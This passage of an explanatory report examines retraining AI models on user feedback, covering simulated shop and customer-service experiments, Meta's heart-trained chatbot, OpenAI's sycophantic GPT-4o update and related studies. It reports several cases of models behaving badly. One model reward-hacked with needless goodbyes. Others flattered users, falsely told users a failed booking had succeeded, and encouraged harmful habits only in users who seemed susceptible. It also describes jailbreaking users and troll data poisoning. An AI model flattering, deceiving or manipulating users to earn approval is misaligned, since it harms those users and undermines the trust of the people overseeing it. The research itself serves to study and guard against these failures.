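Kongsilp then continued the test for a year with the self-judge that had the user's words. Its five runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, had fallen back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three at zero. A single run that used the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 on. Three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning didn't prevent the decline in further 14-day runs.

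### When users thank the assistant for failing

Kongsilp next used a separate model as the judge. It was given the user's request, words and next move, but never the purchase. The judge stayed fixed during each run, so training the shopping model couldn't make it more lenient. In its first version, with users who reacted plainly to the outcome, four of five runs were at 34 to 59 on day 14.

The next experiment used more lifelike users. For example, when the assistant bought nothing, they politely gave up half the time. A second version of the reader, trained on labels from a larger language model, often scored this politeness as approval. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three, which had each learned from one to three polite give-ups on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 after that night and never recovered. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers, received nothing,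 thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence.

Kongsilp tried to make training less sensitive to single examples by waiting for five new examples before training and giving long attempts no more weight than short ones. Two of five runs still ended at 0 to 3.

A third, stricter version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer real approvals, identifying 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%.

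Four of the five runs with the stricter reader scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached by runs with the true outcome. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs with the stricter reader faded. That reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the true outcome was used. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the decline, because runs with the first reader learned from even fewer examples and kept their gains. But those runs ended on day 14, when the stricter reader's runs were also still doing well. Each night's training also reused the 150 most recent steps, which cover about three weeks at two attempts a day. The model therefore kept training on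 the same few purchases, which may have made it too dependent on them. A run that learned from only two true successes a day would help show whether scarcity caused the decline.

In the shop, the users always knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp's last experiment used *τ²*-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer, played by another language model, can't see. The customers were sincerely grateful and the stricter reader interpreted them correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. In one, a customer asked for all their flights to be cancelled and thanked the assistant, although the assistant hadn't completed the task.

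After 30 days of learning from such reactions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of its exam tasks, down from 23%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 21% to 15%. Interpreting the reactions more accurately could not have prevented these declines, because the customers didn't know that the tasks had failed.

Correct examples also caused harm on this benchmark. With the true outcome as judge, the larger model's score still fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which its training did not include, fell from 32% to 10%. Each combination of judge and model size had only three runs, and there were no runs without training, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

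### How closely failed examples predict the final score

Across 97 of the 14-day shop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (Spearman's rank correlation of −0.81). A correlation of −1 would mean that the order of the runs by share of failures was exactly the reverse of their order by final score, and a correlation of about 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

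The figure makes the link look stronger than it is within any one method. Twenty-five of the runs judged examples by the true outcome, so they accepted no failures, and all of them scored at least 60. Without those runs the correlation is −0.61. Among the self-judged runs, the share of failures in the accepted examples ranged from 17% to 47% and did little to predict which runs would do well. Causation also runs both ways, because a model that has stopped working produces only failures, so any example the judge then accepts is a failure.

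The first night gives better evidence, because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the remaining 13, one never learned from anything and ended at 6, and the other 12 ended at 28 or higher.

Some features of the shop made the damage unusually severe. The model mainly had to learn to complete a purchase. It bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after 14 days with the true outcome, but the products matched the requests no better. In the runs that collapsed, the model had stopped buying. When the model politely gives up, it has usually bought nothing, so training on those attempts reinforced not buying. With no more than six accepted attempts on the first night, one or two failures could also make up most of the training, whereas a few wrong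 labels among the office's thousands of messages would do far less damage.

### Real users and larger models

Kongsilp's users were all simulated, and real users may be less polite when they give up. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from *τ*-bench, the predecessor of *τ²*-bench, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's turns.

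But the people couldn't see the database either, and they judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the official check to be successful. They were probably right about some of them, because the check accepts only one final state of the database when a task may have several good solutions, and later audits found faults in the benchmark. The participants were also acting out a role, with no money or flights of their own at stake. Still, the result suggests that blunter users would also misjudge outcomes they can't see.

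Repeated retraining has worked where people could see the outcome. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers describe abstract shapes to an 8-billion-parameter model, which had to select the right ones from a set of ten. A fixed copy of the original model checked the workers' next messages for signs of approval or annoyance. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the data so far. The model's success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. When the researchers brought back the first version during the last round, it succeeded 33% of the time, so people hadn't simply become better at giving instructions.

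Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, report a similar gain from a game in which people directed a character around a 3D world and clicked to approve or disapprove as it moved. About 7% of the rewards derived from these clicks were wrong. Over 11 rounds, the share of instructions the character followed correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Here people did adapt, and the first version scored 70.4% when the researchers brought it back at the end. This adaptation accounts for 3.7 of the 15.4 percentage points gained.

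The two studies found different effects of negative feedback. Suhr and Artzi's system learned more slowly without it, while Chen and colleagues got their best results by training only on approved actions. The number of possible actions may explain the difference. Suhr and Artzi's character could only move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stop, so a "no" ruled out one of five options. Chen and colleagues' model could choose many combinations of shapes, and a "no" didn't show which would have been better. For an office sorter with five folders, a "no" would also rule out one of five options, but a correction that names the right folder is more useful.

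Both studies support Kongsilp's view that learning from users works when users can see the result and few failures get into the training data. But each study used paid participants, a single task and at most 11 updates, which is too few updates to rule out a fade like the one between days 14 and 60. Chen and colleagues say their model probably lost some of its other abilities.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also reports that training on real chatbot conversations improved how well models followed instructions without weakening their other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, found much the same with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They split each user message into corrections that any good answer would need, optional preferences, and parts with nothing to learn from. About 38% of the parts fell into the last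 group, and the method didn't train towards them. Only 50.4% of the real tasks came with fully usable feedback, compared with 97.0% of the simulated ones.

These results don't contradict Kongsilp's, because other companies' models had written the replies in the logs. The new model wasn't learning from its predecessor's output, so errors couldn't build up from one version to the next. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) describes something closer to a real loop, in which a chatbot improved further when its developers retrained it on crowdworkers' feedback from earlier rounds. Comments on a particular fault, such as a bad search query, helped more than ratings of the whole reply.

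### Choosing what to train on

Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only if the user could check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions. Most corrections in the office pass this test, because a clerk who moves a message has read it and can see which folder it was in. Suppose the office also uses a model to draft replies, and the clerk approves one that tells a customer the refund has gone through. She can judge the tone but probably not whether the payment was made, so the system should wait for confirmation from the accounts before it treats the draft as a good example. If she responds to a draft with only "thanks", the system should learn nothing from it, because it is unclear whether she is approving the draft.

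Strict filtering leaves fewer examples, and those that remain may be lopsided. Suppose half of the 600 corrections in a month end up in Complaints, although complaints make up 15% of the mail. Training the sorter on the corrections alone would give it far too many complaints. If the office adds the corrections to 10,000 older messages in the normal proportions, complaints make up 17% of the total, and the training data still includes plenty of orders and invoices. A chatbot's training data can similarly keep examples of every kind of task, including those that recent users haven't mentioned.

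The judge should stay fixed while the model changes, as Kongsilp's separate reader and the one in Chen's study did. Chen and colleagues found that theirs remained accurate as the conversations changed. A fixed judge can still become outdated, for example when the manager changes the refund rule. Someone then has to revise the judge as a separate step and check it on reactions whose meaning is already known.

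It also seems safer to train each candidate from the original model than to continue from the latest version, which may carry over earlier damage. Suhr and Artzi started afresh in every round, as did Chen's best system. One of Chen's other systems, which continued from the previous version, got worse in the second and third rounds and began to produce invalid commands. That system also used a different training method, so continuing from the previous version may not have caused the decline.

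### A test that can block a release

The release test should compare the two versions message by message. Suppose the current sorter gets 450 of 500 test messages right and the candidate gets 460. If the candidate fixed 20 errors and made 10 new ones, the gain could be due to chance. Dividing the net gain by the square root of the number of changes gives 10 ÷ √30, or 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. If the candidate fixed 12 errors and made 2 new ones, the same net gain is 2.7 standard errors, which is above the threshold.

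New errors also matter because, as *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) points out, a model can become more accurate overall while one person's results get worse, and people lose trust when something that used to work stops working. The office should read the new errors and set a minimum score for each folder. Suppose 25 of the 500 test messages are job applications. The current model files 20 of them correctly and the candidate files only 10, but the candidate gets 15 more messages right in other folders. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, even though the candidate misfiles 15 of the 25 applications. A small folder needs extra test messages, because 25 give only a rough score.

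Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Between days 14 and 30, the runs with the stricter reader lost about one point a day, too little for a 50-task exam to detect from one day to the next. A comparison with the best earlier version would have revealed the drop within a couple of weeks. The office should keep one good version as a fixed reference.

The test set also becomes less reliable as the office reuses it to choose between versions. If the office tests ten equally accurate versions, whose mistakes are unrelated, on the same 500 messages, the highest-scoring one will score about two percentage points above its true accuracy by luck. The office therefore needs fresh test messages from time to time, and a separate audit set to measure the released version.

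A candidate that passes can go to a random share of users while the rest keep the old version. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020) describes an online game that randomly chose one of several chatbot versions for each short episode and recorded whether the player continued to another episode. Running the versions side by side prevents users' adaptation from being mistaken for an improvement in the model. Simulated users are cheaper but can overstate the model's performance. In Zhou's study, the same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

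Kongsilp's morning exams only measured the model and never blocked an update. In the three runs that learned from polite give-ups, the score fell from about 13 to between 0 and 3 overnight, so even a crude test would have stopped the release. If problems appear after release, the office can go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, but that isn't enough if the bad examples stay in the training data. The run that learned from a single give-up under the stricter reader still scored zero after 60 days because it kept retraining on its early mistakes. The office would have to find and remove the harmful examples before training again, which is why the first step of the cycle records the version behind each piece of feedback.

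## Learning from the ratings and reactions of chatbot users

The office's 20 staff can name the right folder for a message, and the manager can settle any dispute. A public chatbot has millions of users maintaining one shared model, and many of their questions have no single right answer. A click on a thumb or heart records whether an answer pleased the user, but not whether it was true or what a better answer would have been. The answer's tone, including any flattery, also affects the rating. The mail sorter doesn't have this problem because it outputs only a folder name.

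### Many ratings from a few people

Users rate very few of the answers they receive. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted ratings in Cider Chat, a chat assistant for software developers. In nine weeks, 372 users had about 6,300 conversations with some 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of the conversations. On Meta's assistant, where users can put a heart on an answer, about 0.1% of messages get one. At that rate, an assistant that sends 100 million messages a day would collect 100,000 hearts daily, which is plenty to train a model.

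Users who rate responses are not a representative sample of all users. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and add that these users often hold extreme opinions. *Working with AI* (2025), which used thumbs ratings from Microsoft's Copilot, warns that people doing some kinds of task may be more critical than people doing others, so it also used a language model to judge whether the assistant had completed each user's task.

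Collecting more reactions doesn't make the sample more representative. Suppose 90% of an assistant's messages answer practical questions and 0.05% of those get a heart, while the other 10% are friendly chat and 0.55% of those get one. The overall rate is 0.1%, but friendly chat gets 55% of the hearts. If the company collects ten times as many hearts, that share will stay the same.

### Training on hearts at Meta

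The fullest public account of training on such ratings comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first compared how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were related to user retention. They counted users as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant, and controlled for how much each person used it on the first day. They chose to train on hearts, which had the strongest positive link with retention. People who like the assistant may both click hearts and return, so this link doesn't show that more hearts would make more people stay.

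Training then took four steps:

1. The team gathered a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and labelled an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't.
2. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability of a heart, which they called P[Love].
3. A chatbot with 70 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt. Training moved the chatbot towards the answer that scored highest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.
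4. Two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, guided the chatbot on separate sets of prompts. These had learned from the judgments of expert annotators.

The labels in the first step count silence as a lack of approval, although most satisfied users click nothing. Hearts also made up 10% of the training examples, about 100 times their natural share, which inflates the scores. Correcting for this divides the odds of a heart by 111, so the reward model's 50% chance becomes about 0.9%. The scores can still rank answers correctly. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts, the average score on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts.

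Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weights (helpfulness, safety, hearts) | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
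| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell too, by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive versions. The paper's introduction nevertheless reports a rise in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% loss of helpfulness.

The gains are small in absolute terms. Out of a million messages, users gave a heart to about 1,000 from the baseline, 1,097 from the moderate version and 1,280 from the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from 1,007 to 1,187. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

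The aggressive version also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time. Users often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model learned this association but not the reason for it. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

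But the goodbyes can't account for much of the 28% rise in hearts. They appeared in about two more answers per hundred, and if a goodbye doubled an answer's chance of a heart, the total would rise by about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

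P[Love] had two other faults that matter more than the goodbyes. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the low scores. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues thought it useful mainly for improving tone and style. They propose rewarding a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye would then raise a response's score only where the user expects one. They had not yet tried this, and instead limited the damage by testing several weights and preferring the moderate one.

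### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar fault in a model with far more users, an update to GPT-4o that reached everyone on ChatGPT by 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

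Even a small weight on thumbs ratings can make training favour flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the primary reward alone favours the frank answer. If the thumbs reward makes up a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.74, so training favours the flattering answer even though the primary reward has four times the weight.

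The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

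The user trial was a weak check on this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would probably do well. Meta's heart predictor has the same limitation when used to test models before release. It predicted users' reactions to versions that hadn't been trained on hearts, but a version trained to score highly on it could pass by exploiting its errors. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

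By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instruction the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review process. It said that behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when user trials looked good and the only evidence against the release was testers' judgment. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, run early trials with volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The power to block a release on qualitative evidence is probably the most useful change, since the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had.

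It remains unclear how much the reward based on users' thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison with a version trained without that reward. It also found that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Why agreeable answers earn good ratings

Experiments suggest that people rate agreement highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants read or held conversations with an AI that either sided with them or didn't. In both settings, they rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

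Ratings from real users show something similar. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, using software that let them analyse the text without reading it. They looked for three kinds of risk to users, which were forming false beliefs, letting the assistant make moral judgments for them, and letting it make their personal decisions. Severe risks were rare, and even the most common, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got more thumbs-up clicks than average.

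The subject of the conversation may explain part of this. The risky conversations were concentrated in areas such as relationships and lifestyle, and Meta's hearts also clustered in emotional conversations, so people may rate almost any answer on these subjects more generously. Self-selection may also contribute, because the raters chose to give feedback. It also makes it hard to interpret a rise in risky conversations that Sharma and colleagues found in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, since the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

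Users also rate responses before they have had time to regret acting on them. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent partners or relatives messages written by the assistant, then came back upset and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Any thumbs-up they had given the draft would still have gone into the data. Users who had taken up conspiracy theories mostly went on believing them, so even a later rating would probably have been favourable.

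Replacing users' clicks with a more carefully trained reward model doesn't fully solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it too sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to mislead the user or take over their decisions.

### Feedback inside the conversation

Most users who never click a rating button still react in what they type next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted these reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing detail. The chats came from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their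 conversations, and used them for everyday tasks.

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, and the share was even higher for later messages. Nearly all of the feedback was negative. These rates are probably too high for chatbots in general, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset that had been selected for feedback. Wang and colleagues cite a rate of about 30%. In their 88,920 WildChat conversations, a language model found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. Even the lowest of these figures is far above the rate of clicks.

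When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect user feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained no feedback.

Praise was a poor guide to good answers. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Liu and colleagues read through them and saw that users often praised the chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (talk it out of its safety rules) and praised harmful answers to encourage more. Training on this praise would reinforce the harmful answers.

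Complaints looked more promising, so the team tested whether what users said in them could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests and trained two smaller models to imitate those answers. The table shows results for one of these models, Vicuna-7B, trained on requests from WildChat. GPT-4 scored its answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, harder requests from real users.

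| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards praised answers and away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using what users complained about gave the best result on short questions and the worst on the hard ones in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Most of the gain on WildBench came from copying a stronger model, and whether the user had complained made little difference.

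### Later studies that found more value in it

Wang and colleagues instead kept each answer that a user had complained about as an example of what to avoid. The model in training then wrote a replacement, using the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training raised the probability of the new answer relative to the old one, and the improved model wrote new replacements for the next round. The WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 55.1 to 58.4 for one with 14 billion. Results were worse when the model wrote the bad example as well as the good one, which suggests that real failures are useful.

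On a second test, AlpacaEval2, most of the larger model's apparent gain came from writing longer answers. Its win rate rose from 36.7% to 48.8% after training, but only from 43.6% to 45.4% when adjusted for answer length. With the same adjustment, the smaller model rose from 39.7% to 42.7%. Most of that gain came from a warm-up on just 491 conversations in which a revised answer had satisfied the user, after which the model had already reached 42.1%.

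In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that poor evaluation had hidden the value of feedback. They took good answers to 500 hard requests and planted four kinds of error in them, such as a reversed condition in code. Two models then tried to improve each damaged answer, with and without a simulated user's remark.

| What the model was told | Larger model fixed the error | Smaller model fixed the error |
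|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "that's wrong", which conveys about as much as a thumbs-down, helped somewhat. With real complaints from chat logs, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

Yet when a strong language model compared the larger model's two revisions, it more often chose the one written without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision with feedback fixed the error and the other did not. The judge chose the repaired answer in 55% of those cases for planted errors and 34% for real complaints. Errors that a model can't find by itself are apparently also hard for a similar model to detect as a judge, and it favours improvements in style instead.

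This could explain some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, because a language model or reward model judged every answer in their study. It can't be the whole explanation, since the same judge's scores showed large gains on MT-Bench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also only revised individual answers, without training a model, so they have not shown that a model learns anything lasting from complaints. Their figures for real complaints are also shaky. The score measured whether a revision had addressed the complaint, which is easier to do for a model that has seen the complaint. Human checkers agreed with the automatic score only a little more often than chance (kappa 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

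A more basic reason for the conflict is that complaints can serve two purposes. If a user who asked for a pasta recipe adds that it should be vegan, the remark tells the chatbot how to fix that answer, but training on it could wrongly teach the chatbot to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter. The evidence therefore supports using complaints to repair the current answer, but using them for training only after removing personal preferences with a better test than a general-purpose judge.

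In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) looked for feedback in how people read. They paid 59 crowdworkers to question chatbots about topics the workers chose, while the website tracked their mouse and, through a webcam, their gaze. In 695 tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side. A reward model given only the text predicted their preference 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A model also given reading behaviour, such as how long a person spent on each answer and how far down they got, was right 64% of the time. The mouse data contributed more than the gaze data, mainly because people have to scroll through long answers.

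The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the cases they later used for testing. Without that selection, the accuracy was 61%.

They also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. On a scale of 1 to 10, training on predictions from text alone improved answers by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that also used mouse movements improved them by 0.35. Training on the workers' own stated preferences improved answers by 0.11, perhaps because the training method could use the confidence levels attached to the predictions, which the stated preferences lacked. These gains are modest, and another language model did most of the scoring. The workers had agreed to the tracking, but Chang and colleagues warn that companies might record such movements without consent. Users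 who don't know that their scrolling is treated as a preference can't correct a mistaken interpretation of it.

### Users who are easy to influence

Before the GPT-4o episode, researchers had shown in simulation that training on users' ratings could produce behaviour worse than flattery, such as deceiving users or encouraging their harmful habits. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with a harmful habit such as drug use and gave good ratings to answers that encouraged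 it, so the model learned to encourage it.

Users are unlikely to all respond like that second group, so Williams and colleagues made only a small share of them do so. When 2% did, the model still learned to encourage those users while treating the rest properly. It recognised the 2% from descriptions of their character, for instance that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

A model can gain approval by encouraging susceptible users even when they are a very small group. Suppose they approve of 90% of encouraging answers and 20% of honest ones, while other users approve of 10% and 80%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is honest with everybody gets 78.8% approval, and one that encourages everybody gets 11.6%. A model that can tell the groups apart and encourages only the susceptible users gets 80.2%. With these approval rates, that approach gets the highest score however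 small the group is. The difference from 78.8% is so small that a company watching its average rating would see nothing unusual.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking, which the filter didn't catch.

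Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the susceptible ones to reward bad behaviour. Later evidence has confirmed some of their assumptions. Real people rate agreeable and disempowering answers highly, and they approve of failed tasks when they can't see the outcome, as in the customer-service tests described earlier. The GPT-4o update showed that a deployed model can become sycophantic after training partly on ratings. Neither OpenAI's account nor Meta's describes a model that learned to pick out susceptible users and treat them differently. But ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this behaviour in the model trained on simulated users when only 2% of them were susceptible, so a company would have to look for it specifically, for example by sending the same request with different descriptions of the user.

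### Hostile users

Some people mislead a chatbot on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, examined conversations from the public release of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate.

To compare defences, Ju and colleagues built an artificial test. Simulated users each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier trained on the labels. Half the users were helpers, who were always right, and half were trolls, who in the standard case gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The best defence has four steps:

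1. Split the data into parts, and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Have that model label the part it hasn't seen, and repeat until it has covered every part.
3. Discard all the labels of any user who disagrees with the predictions too often.
4. From the remaining users, discard only the individual labels that conflict with the predictions.

A single disagreement with the model proves little about a user, so it helps to look at the user's overall record. If the model is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the trolls' choices, a helper will disagree with it on 20% of messages and a troll on 68%. Discarding every user who disagrees on at least six out of ten messages would then remove about 81% of trolls and fewer than 1% of helpers. Discarding individual conflicting labels instead would remove a fifth of each helper's labels.

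The table shows the classifier's error rate. With helpers alone it was 4%.

| Defence | Standard trolls | Trolls who submit only disguised abuse and call it safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 12% | 28% |
| Discard all troll labels (if known) | 8% | 5% |

The last column shows where the approach fails and filtering does more harm than good. These trolls supply difficult messages with no obvious swear words, and no helper in the data has labelled anything similar correctly, so the model has no correct examples to check the trolls' labels against.

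In the BlenderBot conversations, a method that considered the user's other messages again detected trolls better than one that judged each message alone, though the test covered only 81 conversations. The bigger obstacle with ratings is that most people leave too few to build up a record. The 372 developers in *Reading Between the Lines* left an average of about half a rating each over nine weeks. An honest user whose tastes differ from the majority's would also look like a troll. Organised groups can do more damage than individuals, because coordinated votes can poison a model's training data while each account looks harmless.

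### Asking a random sample

One remedy for unrepresentative ratings is to choose whom to ask. In January 2026 Meta described doing this for Reels, Facebook's short videos. The recommender had relied on likes, shares and viewing time, which can show that a video held someone's attention but not that it interested them. Meta now asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the last video matched their interests.

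Meta weights the replies because some viewers are less likely to answer than others. Suppose frequent and occasional viewers each account for half the sessions. Frequent viewers reply 10% of the time, and 80% of their replies report satisfaction. Occasional viewers reply 2% of the time, and 40% of their replies report satisfaction. A simple average puts satisfaction at 73%. If each reply from an occasional viewer counts five times, the figure is 60%. This assumes that the occasional viewers who reply resemble those who don't, which weighting can't guarantee.

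A small model then learns to predict the survey answers from the main recommender's existing predictions, and its estimates move videos up or down the ranking. According to the surveys, 48.3% of the videos that Meta's old rules picked out as matching a viewer's interests did match them, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The new model also found a larger share of the videos that interested people, 66.1% against 45.4%. In a trial with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. These changes alone would be weak evidence, since the system was trained to produce them, but total engagement also rose by 5.2%.

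A chatbot's maker could likewise survey users about a random sample of answers and use the responses as a rough audit set for satisfaction. This would correct for who responds, but people would still rate flattery highly. Asking a day or a week later, when users know how the advice turned out, might capture some of the regret that Sharma and colleagues describe. Meta's results concern videos, so they don't show whether either kind of survey would improve a chatbot.

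### What the companies do now

Published accounts suggest that chatbot makers treat users' ratings as one signal among several. OpenAI's list of reward signals also includes correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its written rules for model behaviour. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, write that training now often includes artificial data generated from such rules, but that human feedback is still central. None of these accounts gives the current weight of users' ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much influence those ratings have.

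Programming tools rely on user feedback more heavily than chatbots do, and the feedback they get is better evidence. Cursor trains the model behind Tab, its code-completion feature, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of work, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had about a fifth fewer to read.

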